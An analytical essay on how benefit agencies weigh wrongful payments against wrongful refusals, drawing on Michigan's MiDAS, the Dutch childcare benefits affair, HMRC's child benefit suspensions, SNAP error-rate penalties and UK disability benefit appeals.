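In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what claimants and employers had reported and could turn a mismatch into a fraud finding without human involvement. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. A finding carried a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

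MiDAS also averaged a worker's quarterly earnings over 13 weeks. A man who earned $800 a week for eight weeks and then lost his job would have earned $6,400 that quarter, or an average of $492 a week. He would therefore appear to have worked during the five weeks when he claimed unemployment benefit. If he received $300 a week in benefit, the agency would demand $1,500 back and add a $6,000 penalty.

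Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Associated Press (2017) had reported a 93% error rate for computer-only cases, based on an earlier stage of the review.

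Adding a person is not enough, since nearly half of the findings made with human involvement were also wrong. The lower reversal rate for these findings does not show how much the investigators helped, because they may have received stronger cases.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases it had overpaid people who did not intend to commit fraud, so an 85% reversal rate also does not mean that 85% of the accused owed nothing. Someone who had honestly received $1,500 too much would owe $1,500, but MiDAS would have demanded $7,500. Averaging accounted for 72% of one batch of 6,872 reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

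The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 and later began refunding $20.8 million. A court approved a further $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to State of Michigan's *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but the Michigan Supreme Court excluded anyone who had first lost money before 9 March 2015. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims.

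### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority combined risk scoring with a recovery rule that could turn a small shortfall into a large debt. From 2013, it used a model to score applications for childcare benefit and had staff check those with the highest scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority later found to be unlawful discrimination.

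Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the tax authority treated them as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90% of it, and a mother can prove that she paid €900 of her €1,000 share. Under a proportional rule, she would be entitled to 90% of €9,900 and would repay €90, but under the all-or-nothing rule she must repay the full €9,000.

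The recovery rule was so severe that even a correct flag could do serious harm, because an investigator who looked hard enough at an honest family's papers might well find a missing receipt. The authority also refused a repayment plan suited to their income to parents it labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent.

The country's highest administrative court had long accepted the all-or-nothing rule, but in October 2019 it ruled that the authority could reclaim money in proportion to the shortfall. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent recognised as a victim. Tens of thousands have qualified, and assessing larger losses has taken years.

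### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to 6.9 million families. Parents normally lose it if they move abroad, but many don't tell HMRC. In 2024, HMRC began a pilot that used Home Office travel records to find claimants who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks.

The records showed who had planned to fly, including some people who never did. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family that missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC knew about this weakness. During the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed people who still had jobs in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants while it asked for proof of residence, and found 61% of them ineligible.

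HMRC then dropped the payroll check for the wider rollout in August 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff were not available, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The rollout also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

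In September 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave Parliament nearly final results. Together with the pilot, they show how low k would have to be to justify immediate suspension, if each case took equally long to settle:

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Suspension is worthwhile only if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,411 | 2,245 | 1.6 |
| First rollout | 14,400 | 9,300 | 0.65 |
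| Northern Ireland, within the first rollout | 744 | 82 | 0.11 |

Northern Ireland's result arose because people there often fly out of the UK and return through Dublin and across the land border, so the records showed their departure but not their return.

The limits would be higher if ineligible people would otherwise have kept their payments for longer than eligible people went without. HMRC settled most eligible cases first, though it cannot say how long families waited on average. If eligible families waited one month and ineligible cases took four, the limit for the first rollout would rise from 0.65 to about 2.6. Once the problems emerged, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible. Even so, when staff finally ran the payroll check that HMRC had dropped, it cleared 5,327 families, who need not have lost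 a payment.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff made each suspension. But staff suspended payments before asking the claimant anything. A person who applies a fixed rule to a computer-selected list gives the claimant little more protection than software would.

HMRC apologised and backdated the payments of eligible families. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC presents the low total as a sign of how few people complained, but its policy was to compensate only people who could show financial loss or distress.

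In March 2026, HMRC restarted the checks with payroll records and better travel data, and it now gives people a month to reply before suspending payments. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by late July were ineligible. This share could change a lot, because about 3,450 cases were still open. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in November to 41% in February.

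### The case for strong checks

Agencies still have reason to look for fraud despite these failures. The first UK rollout found about 9,300 families receiving money they were not entitled to, and HMRC estimates the savings at £60 million. HMRC also considered asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which would burden millions of honest families and cut off some who missed the letter. A targeted check is better for most people, as long as it starts by asking the claimant about their eligibility.

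Weak checks can be expensive. State audits found that Michigan's unemployment agency, which ran MiDAS, lost more than $8 billion to waste and fraud, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Approval of $55M Michigan class-action lawsuit involving unemployment payments delayed a month*. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that one audit found over $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes.

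During the pandemic, organised criminals used stolen identities to claim American unemployment benefits in bulk. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud in these programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion. An attack like this raises the base rate of fraud. If half of one week's new online claims are fake, 95% of the invented detector's flags will be right, compared with 27% in normal times. An agency may then have good reason to hold back new payments that it would normally make at once.

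The agency also has to limit those measures to the claims under attack. Legal Reader reports that Michigan later agreed to pay about $55 million over its improper attempts to reclaim pandemic benefits, and that about $34 million of this will go to 23,212 people after costs. The same agency could therefore pay criminals billions and wrongly pursue thousands of other claimants.

### How much auditing deters fraud

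Checks can also deter false claims. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this, in which people know the chance of an audit and decide whether to lie. Audits catch some liars but also wrongly accuse some honest applicants.

Suppose approval is worth $1,000, faking an application costs $200 in effort, and anyone accused loses the $1,000 and pays a $3,000 penalty. Being caught therefore leaves a person $4,000 worse off than getting away with it. If p is the chance that an audit catches a liar, faking pays only when

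1,000 − 200 − 4,000p > 0

Faking stops paying once p reaches 20%. Now suppose audits wrongly accuse honest people half as often as they catch liars. An honest person expects to lose 4,000 × p ÷ 2, so honest people stop applying once p passes 50%. If 60% of potential applicants are qualified, the model gives these results:

| Chance of catching a liar | What people do | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
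| 0% | Unqualified people lie and succeed | 60% |
| 10% | Unqualified people still lie | 61% |
| 20% | Lying stops | 94% |
| 40% | Nobody lies, but audits accuse more honest people | 88% |
| 60% | Qualified people stop applying | 40% |

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy peaks when there is just enough auditing to deter lying, provided that deterring all the liars is worth more than the wrongful accusations required to do so. More auditing than that only harms honest applicants, because there are no liars left to deter. In simulations with a more varied population, accuracy and welfare also peaked at a moderate level of auditing.

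An agency can deter the same lie with frequent audits and light penalties or with rare audits and heavy ones. In the example, doubling the audit rate to 40% and halving the total loss to $2,000 leaves a liar's expected loss at $800. An honest person's expected loss also stays at $400, but it becomes a 20% chance of losing $2,000 instead of a 10% chance of losing $4,000. The rarer, larger loss is worse if it does disproportionate damage, for example by making someone lose their home. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer heavy penalties and few audits, because audits cost money. Michigan's fourfold penalty looks much like this approach.

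The model isn't based on benefit data, and it assumes that every false claim is a calculated lie. The National Audit Office finds that most fraud and error in child benefit occurs because people don't report a change in their circumstances. Some are hiding the change, but others forget or misunderstand the rules. A harsher penalty will do little to stop those who forget or misunderstand, and a reminder would probably work better.

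### How much certainty each response needs

The earlier cut-off formula also works for each response separately. If c is the probability that a claimant is not entitled, H is the harm of acting against someone who is entitled, and B is the loss prevented by acting against someone who is not, the agency should

act if c ≥ H ÷ (H + B)

In an invented example, someone receives $100 a month and may have been overpaid $2,000. A dollar withheld during a two-month enquiry counts four times as much as a dollar overpaid, and a dollar of false debt counts nine times as much because a large demand can use up a family's savings. The penalty is $8,000, and its only benefit is the fraud it deters, worth $2,000.

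| Response | Harm if entitled | Loss prevented if not | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paying and ask for evidence | 25 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Suspend during the enquiry | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Reclaim $2,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Add the penalty | 72,000 | 2,000 | 97% |

The more a response would hurt an honest person relative to what it saves, the more certain the agency has to be before acting. A flag that is right 27% of the time is reliable enough to justify sending a letter, but far too unreliable to justify suspending a payment.

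More evidence can make a flag more reliable. Suppose a payroll check clears 80% of the honest people flagged and mistakenly clears 5% of the fraudsters. This leaves 980 honest people and 1,710 fraudsters, so 64% of those still flagged are fraudsters. Another check with the same accuracy would raise that share to 89%, which is enough to suspend payments but not quite enough to demand money back.

The extra checks help this much only if their errors differ from the detector's. A payroll record can correct a misleading flight record because it comes from an employer. When people didn't reply, Robodebt had no second source and used the same annual income figure to raise the suspicion and to calculate the debt.

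Failure to reply to a letter can count as further evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on the earlier checks. If half the people flagged are ineligible, and ineligible people are nearly five times as likely as eligible people to ignore a letter, then 83% of those who don't reply are ineligible, compared with 20% in the earlier example of a routine paperwork review. Under these figures, 83% would be barely enough to justify a suspension.

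An automatic response needs even more certainty, because nobody looks for the detail that would clear a person, and because one bad rule can harm thousands of people before anyone notices. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of its rollout and about 22,000 in the next seven. If it had waited for the results of the first 2,000, it could have found the problem before most of the suspensions. An agency should therefore test a rule on a small group while payments continue, and test it again whenever it changes the data, the checks or the staff. HMRC could not tell from its pilot how accurate the checks would be without the payroll step.

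The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that the government should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes the amount, unless the law expressly allows it. Waiting does little harm if the debt is real, since the agency can still collect it later. A fraudster may use the time to hide the money, but an agency with good evidence of this could ask a court to freeze the funds.

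Agencies need a different response to stolen identities because the money is usually gone within days. Holding a new claim's first payment for two days while staff confirm who applied does little harm to most honest applicants and can stop the whole theft. But some honest applicants will have nothing to live on in the meantime, so the agency should offer a quick identity check in person and pay them as soon as they pass.

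## Choosing which errors are counted

An agency can adopt an error ratio, k, of 4 and still give its managers a reason to refuse people. If their performance figures cover only the money they pay out, wrongful refusals won't appear, and stricter checks will seem only to improve performance. In SNAP, the US food benefit, for example, the federal government measures both wrong payments and wrong refusals but penalises states financially only for wrong payments.

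### How SNAP measures its errors

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays for SNAP benefits, and state agencies decide who gets them. Each month, every state draws one random sample of households that receive SNAP and another of households that it has refused, suspended or cut off. For the first sample, auditors go through the file again, re-interview the household and work out what it should have received. States review about 50,000 such cases a year and USDA checks about half of them again, according to FOX 4's *USDA* (2026). The results produce the payment error rate:

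payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

SNAP's payment error rate excludes small errors, and the threshold was $57 in fiscal year 2025, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Error Tolerance Threshold for FY 2026* (2025). USDA (2026) announced a national rate of 10.62% for that year, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of this and underpayments 1.33, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. The rate does not measure fraud. Most of the errors are unintentional, as APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, points out.

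The rate counts a dollar underpaid the same as a dollar overpaid, so k is 1 for these errors. It doesn't count wrongful refusals, so k is zero for them. If a family entitled to $300 a month receives $100, the rate includes a $200 error. If the state wrongly refuses the family, the rate omits the $300 loss.

The second sample produces a separate figure, the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which covers late or unclear letters as well as wrong decisions to deny or cut off benefits. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear notice makes a case an error even if the denial was correct. In fiscal year 2024, CAPER was 43.81% nationally and 82.30% in Georgia, according to NCDHHS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a table of rates by state. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, mistakenly treats figures like these as the share of people whom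 states wrongly denied or cut off. In fiscal year 2023, CAPER was 44.5%, but only 17% of the decisions themselves were inaccurate, according to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

Still, at 17%, about one in six refusals, suspensions and closures was wrong, and some wrongly excluded people are not counted in that rate. FRAC explains that when an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records the denial as correct because the interview was not completed.

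States with high payment error rates have long faced financial penalties. A state with a CAPER above the national average must write an improvement plan but pays no penalty. USDA gave bonuses for good performance, including a low CAPER, until Congress abolished them in 2018.

### The 2025 cost-sharing law

The July 2025 law that widened SNAP's work requirement also raised the price of payment errors. The federal government had always paid the full cost of benefits. Under the new law, a state pays a share that depends on its payment error rate. The schedule below comes from Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026), and the number of states at each level from Brookings, a research institute:

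| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States at this level in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 15%, after a delay | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

Under current law, states start paying on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal year 2028. Each state's share that year will depend on its 2025 or 2026 error rate, whichever is lower. After that, the share will depend on the rate from three years earlier, so decisions states make now will affect their bills in 2030.

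States with an error rate of at least 13.33% in 2025 don't start paying until October 2028, and those that reach it in 2026 don't start until October 2029. A state at 13.2% in both years would therefore pay 15% of its benefit costs in fiscal year 2028, while a state at 13.4% would pay nothing. The delay gives these states time to improve, but a state just below 13.33% could save money by making more errors.

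On 6 December 2026, the leaders of the two agriculture committees published a farm bill that would delay the state payments by two years, to fiscal year 2030, according to Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026). They hope to pass it by the end of the year, according to MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026). The contents list in the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) includes a report on "all identified payment errors", but none of the SNAP section titles mentions wrongful denials.

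### How refusing eligible people can lower the rate

Suppose a state pays 100,000 households a total of $20 million a month and gets $1.24 million of it wrong. Its payment error rate is 6.2%, so it must pay 5% of its benefit costs, or $12 million a year.

Among these households are 1,000 that are eligible but whose claims look doubtful because their working hours change every week. They receive $200,000 a month, and the state makes $60,000 in errors on their benefits, half overpayments and half underpayments. If the state refuses all 1,000, its errors fall to $1.18 million out of $19.8 million, or 5.96%. The state then pays nothing, which saves it $12 million a year, while the eligible households it refused lose $2.4 million a year in food benefits.

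CAPER would record some of the damage. If the state already refused or closed 20,000 cases a year and was wrong in 17% of them, the extra 1,000 wrong decisions would raise that share to 21%. The state might then have to write an improvement plan.

The example works because the 1,000 households had more errors than average. If a state has total errors E and total benefits B, and refuses a group with errors e and benefits b, its new rate is

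(E − e) ÷ (B − b)

This is lower than the old rate whenever e ÷ b is greater than E ÷ B. The formula doesn't depend on whether the group is eligible. The incentive is therefore to drop people whose circumstances make benefits hard to calculate, such as those with irregular wages or changing households.

A real state could not aim this precisely, because USDA estimates the rate from a sample, and chance alone can move the estimate by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A state close to a threshold still gains, on average, from refusing complicated cases.

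#### What happened in Arizona

Arizona's SNAP caseload fell from about 925,000 people in January 2025 to 435,196 in April 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that links the drop to the error-rate rule. Nationally, the number of recipients fell by 9% between July 2025 and February 2026. *What to know about USDA’s new SNAP payment error rate for Arizona*, from the Arizona Center for Economic Progress, gives the state's 2025 payment error rate as 10.80%. That rate would put Arizona in the 15% band, so the state had a strong reason to act.

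KJZZ (2026) reports that, as part of its efforts to reduce errors, the state let fewer applicants declare facts such as their income without proof, and that more applications were denied as a result. Interviews by ProPublica suggest that some of the people denied were eligible.

Nobody can yet tell how many of the people who left were eligible, or how many left because of the error rate. The 2025 law also tightened work requirements. Arizona's eligibility staff had also shrunk from 1,370 to 880 in a year, which would cause delays and mistakes under any rule. Arizona's CAPER was a fairly low 28.85% in fiscal year 2024, but that was before the caseload fell.

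Other states are making similar changes. Legislators in 35 states introduced about 100 bills in 2026 in response to the law, according to *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2026). Many would make SNAP harder to get, often without evidence that they would reduce payment errors. For example, bills in nine states would require US citizens to provide more proof of citizenship.

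### Using AI to reduce payment errors

States can also lower the rate by calculating benefits correctly. In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated one way to do this, in which an experienced member of staff checks a case before the state pays it. No state has enough staff to check everything, so the study compares three ways of choosing what to check:

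- With risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Staff start at the top and check the same parts of each case, such as wages and rent.
- With AI-based review, a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wage a caseworker entered. Staff check only the flags.
- With combined review, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases that have no flags.

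The data are USDA's public records of audited SNAP cases from 48 states and Washington, D.C. The risk model was trained on cases from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and the simulation used cases from 2024. These records leave out households that auditors found ineligible, so the starting error rates are generally a few percentage points below the official ones, which makes the 6% target easier to reach.

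Of the 49 jurisdictions, 27 started at or above 6%:

| Review method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Risk-based | 25 |
| AI-based | 19 |
| Combined | 26 |

Combined review was cheaper than risk-based review in 22 of the 25 jurisdictions where both reached the target. In the median jurisdiction, risk-based review cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone quickly brought California's error rate below 6%, but not Massachusetts's, because too many of the errors there left no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. Washington, D.C. needed to eliminate 57% of its error dollars, but combined review eliminated only 55%.

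No AI system read any case files for this study. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that staff would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors. An ordinary check of one part of a case took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of success.

Much of the cost advantage follows from these assumptions. An hour spent on 12 flags corrects 7.7 errors on average. An hour of ordinary checks covers six parts of a case and would correct only three errors even if all six parts contained one. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary checks to 80%, risk-based review cost 2.8 times as much as combined review, down from seven times as much. AI flags alone could bring between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which errors the AI could detect. The study gives good reason to run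 a pilot, but a state could not use it to predict how much it would save.

The simulation's objective is to get the payment error rate below 6% with the least staff time, and that objective does not include wrongful denials. All the households in the data were receiving SNAP, so the simulation could not have counted people whom a state had refused. Correcting underpayments helps some families, but a fifth of the flags are false. In practice, a false flag could lead to a request for documents that an eligible applicant fails to provide. The state would then refuse the application, and the refusal would not raise the state's payment error rate.

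Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the study does not show whether such tools would reduce wrongful denials, and recommends that pilots measure delays, paperwork and access to the correct benefit as well as payment errors. Before refusing people benefits, a state could also run the same AI on their files to look for evidence that they qualify.

### What British and American statistics leave out

The British government publishes separate estimates of unclaimed benefits and payment errors. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that in the year to March 2025 it overpaid £9.5 billion, or 3.3% of benefit spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion, or 0.4%.

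The DWP originally put underpayments for 2022–23 at £3.3 billion. It then stopped including cases where people received too little because they had not told the department something about their circumstances, and its figure for 2023–24 was £1.1 billion. The DWP now reports these cases as "unfulfilled eligibility", but it still counts overpayments caused by the same sort of claimant mistake.

Neither figure includes people who never claim. The DWP estimated separately that in 2021–22 up to 880,000 families entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, did not receive it, missing out on up to £2.1 billion. The consultancy Policy in Practice estimated in 2024 that people in Britain fail to claim £23 billion a year across all benefits and related help, such as council tax reductions. That is more than twice what the DWP overpays, though it is a rougher estimate because nobody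 checked each family's circumstances.

The UK's public auditor has declined for more than 30 years to give the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts a clean opinion because of overpayments and underpayments. Unclaimed benefits don't affect that opinion, because the accounts cover only what the department spends.

The US government's general rules have a similar gap. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 defines an improper payment as one that should not have been made or that was made in the wrong amount, including an underpayment. A refusal involves no payment, so it cannot count as an improper one. Agencies must also report payments that they cannot confirm as correct because documents are missing. A payment made without a required payslip on file therefore goes into the statistics as a possible error, but a refusal for lack of the same payslip does not.

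### Finding the people who are missing

An agency that audits only its own cases cannot find someone who never applied, because that person has no case. People who give up halfway may have no case either, or a file that shows a correct closure. Suppose 1,000 people in a district are entitled to a benefit. The agency pays 800 of them and wrongly refuses 60. Another 40 abandon their applications and 100 never apply. The exclusion error rate that the agency reports will depend on where it looks:

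| What the agency examines | Wrongly excluded people found | Apparent exclusion error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments only | 0 of 800 | 0% |
| Payments and refusals | 60 of 860 | 7% |
| Payments, refusals and abandoned applications | 100 of 900 | 11% |
| The whole district | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

Auditing refusals is the easiest improvement. The agency picks some at random and investigates each as thoroughly as it would a suspected fraud. If it checks 400 and finds that 17% were wrong, the true share is probably between 13% and 21%. Appeals can't replace a random sample, because people who appeal are likely to be more confident or better informed than those who don't. The auditor should also speak to the applicant. When an agency refuses someone for a missing document, the file will nearly always support the refusal, because the document that would prove the person eligible is not in it.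 The same method works for abandoned applications if the agency keeps a record of unfinished forms and missed interviews.

Researchers can find people who never applied by linking benefit records to other data, such as tax returns or a census, and looking for people who seem to qualify but receive nothing. The US Census Bureau does this by matching SNAP records from participating states with its largest annual household survey. Linked records can cover a whole population cheaply, but they miss cash earnings and recent changes, and they work worst for people who appear in few official records. They are reliable enough to estimate how many people are missing out or to invite someone to apply, but not to decide a claim, as Robodebt's use of annual tax data showed.

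A household survey can reach people whom official records miss. Interviewers ask a random sample about income, family and benefits, and analysts apply the eligibility rules to the answers. USDA used survey data in this way to estimate that 88% of eligible people received SNAP in fiscal year 2022, which implies an exclusion error rate of 12%.

However, many people don't report the benefits they receive when surveyed. When the economists Bruce Meyer, Nikolas Mittag and Robert Goerge linked survey answers to food stamp records in Illinois and Maryland, they found that roughly a quarter to a half of recipient households had not reported the benefit, depending on the survey. An analyst who relied on the answers alone would count those households as excluded. It is therefore best to take income from the survey and benefit receipt from the agency's records.

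### The case for measuring payments

Defenders of the payment error rate can point out that it is unusually easy to audit. Every payment has a date, an amount and a recipient, and a second auditor can check the first auditor's answer by applying the same rules. Wrongful exclusion is harder to measure because an auditor has to work out what the excluded person would have received, sometimes without that person's help. A state that faces a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars can reasonably demand a figure it can check.

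The payment error rate also makes states and years comparable, since they all follow the same procedure. It measures whether the government spent taxpayers' money as the law requires, which they have a right to know. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, argues against the proposed delay because it would let states with high error rates continue to charge federal taxpayers for improper benefits. When the federal government pays for all of a state's mistakes, the state has little reason to spend its own money on preventing them.

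These are good reasons to keep the measure and attach some money to it. They do not justify leaving refusals out of the financial incentives, because states already sample refusals at random every month. CAPER in its present form would be a poor basis for penalties, since a state could lower its rate a great deal by rewriting its letters. The part of CAPER that records whether the decision was right would be a much better basis.

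USDA could put a dollar value on those wrong decisions and add them to the payment errors:

combined rate = (overpayments + underpayments + k × benefits wrongly refused) ÷ (benefits paid + benefits wrongly refused)

In the earlier example, refusing the 1,000 eligible households lowered the payment error rate from 6.2% to 5.96%. If those were the state's only wrongful refusals, a k of 1 would raise the combined rate to 6.9%. At that rate, the state would still pay 5% of its benefit costs, so refusing the households would no longer save it $12 million a year. A k of 4 would raise the combined rate to 9.9% and the state's share to 10%, nearly doubling its bill. The formula should also weight underpayments by k, since they too are a form of wrongful exclusion.

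A combined rate would be less precise than the payment error rate, because auditors would have to estimate what each refused household should have received. It would also miss people who never applied, and a state could still discourage applications by making its forms longer or its phone lines harder to reach. So USDA would also need to publish a survey-based estimate of exclusion alongside the combined rate. That estimate might be too uncertain to determine a state's bill, but it could show when more eligible people are receiving nothing while the error rate falls.

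## Arranging how wrong decisions are corrected

The harm of an error grows with each month it lasts, so how strict an agency's initial decisions should be depends partly on how quickly it corrects mistakes.

Suppose, as in the earlier welfare-weight example, that a month of wrongful exclusion does four times as much harm as a month of wrongful inclusion, and that the agency catches an overpayment after four months on average. A wrongful refusal that lasts one month then does as much harm as a typical overpayment, so the error ratio, k, equals the number of months the refusal lasts. For the 1,000 applicants in the invented programme, this gives:

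| Time until the agency reverses a wrongful refusal | k | Pay if the probability of entitlement is at least | Best of the three score cut-offs | Entitled people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 67% | 30 | 80 of 200 |
| Eight months | 8 | 11% | 50 | 16 of 200 |

Both rows have the same applicants, scores and values. An agency that reverses its mistakes within two weeks can reasonably refuse people whom an agency with an eight-month queue should pay.

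The right cut-off can therefore change even if the eligibility rules don't. British social security appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 weeks at the start of 2013, according to *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute. If doubling the wait raises k from 4 to 8, the agency should start paying when the probability that a claimant is eligible reaches 11%, instead of 20%.

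### Do wrongful refusals correct themselves?

The table assumes that everyone who is wrongly refused gets the decision reversed. The designers of Kenya's insurance premiums similarly expected overcharged poor people to appeal and undercharged rich people to keep quiet. Few people report that they have been overpaid, but this justifies strictness only if most wrongly refused people challenge the decision and win quickly.

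Good figures exist for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a disability. Someone who disputes a decision must ask the DWP to reconsider it before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025:

| | Initial decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
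|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Share that led to a request for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that the DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| Share of all decisions that a tribunal hearing overturned | 3% | 1% |

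Most people who accepted an initial decision had little reason to challenge it, since 54% of these decisions awarded the benefit. Those who asked for a reconsideration were clearly unhappy with the decision, and 84% of them got no change. Yet only 34% of reconsiderations led to an appeal, so about six in ten of those who got no change did not appeal.

Some of them probably decided that the DWP was right. But Disability Rights UK reports that when the department asked people why they had stopped at this point, the most common answer, given by 37%, was that an appeal would be too stressful. An illness that entitles someone to a disability benefit can also stop them from appealing. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, quotes a claimant who had no "strength or energy to face appeal" because the application had already made their symptoms worse.

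People who do challenge a decision wait a long time. The median reconsideration took 43 days in April 2026. Appeals across all social security benefits that ended between April and June had taken 37 weeks on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Someone who needs both stages can therefore expect to wait about ten months. This wait will probably grow, because the tribunal received 46,000 new cases in those three months and closed only 31,000.

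In 2025, Michigan denied Medicaid coverage to Marie Noon, an eligible disabled woman in Brighton, because of an error in the state's benefits system. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *'I just wanted to give up'*, report that she had to push back for months before the state reversed its mistake. Noon is a former bank manager who describes herself as "tech-savvy", yet she wanted to give up several times. Someone less confident with forms and computers might well have given up, leaving the state with no sign of its error.

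The share of people who get a reversal can matter more than the speed of appeals. Suppose that a wrongly refused person who never wins a reversal goes without the benefit for a year and then applies again successfully. The average wrongful refusal would last:

| Share of wrongly refused people who win a reversal | If a reversal takes two weeks | If a reversal takes eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 months | 8 months |
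| 50% | 6.3 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 10.9 months | 11.6 months |

If only one in ten wrongly excluded people wins a reversal, faster appeals shorten the average time without benefits by less than a month. An agency cannot justify a strict cut-off by pointing to a fast appeals process that few people use.

Overpaid people may stay silent, but the agency knows whom it pays and can check them, which also weakens the other half of the self-correction argument. In the five years to April 2026, the DWP's planned reviews of PIP ended 16% of awards and reduced another 6%. Many of those people had recovered since their last assessment, so the earlier payments may have been correct. Still, the reviews find overpaid people without relying on complaints. They also raised 15% of awards, but people who were refused get no planned review.

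### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

Claimants won 65% of the hearings about initial PIP decisions, but hearings overturned only 3% of all initial decisions. Neither figure shows how often the DWP's initial decisions are wrong, because most people never reach a hearing.

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 60 win. Even if the tribunal is always right, this shows only that at least 60 refusals were wrong and at least 40 were correct. The error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on how many of the 900 people who did not appeal were wrongly refused.

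About 350,000 people had an initial PIP decision reconsidered, got no change, and did not appeal. If they had all appealed and a fifth had won, tribunals would have overturned another 70,000 decisions. If they had won as often as the people who went to a hearing, the number would have been nearly 230,000. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which favours the lower figure, but some are too ill to try. A random audit of refusals would show which figure is closer.

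A tribunal may also overturn a decision that was reasonable when the agency made it, because the claimant has since provided new evidence. The refusal was still a wrongful exclusion when measured by verified need. But the remedy would be to collect better evidence at the start, while retraining the decision-maker would achieve little.

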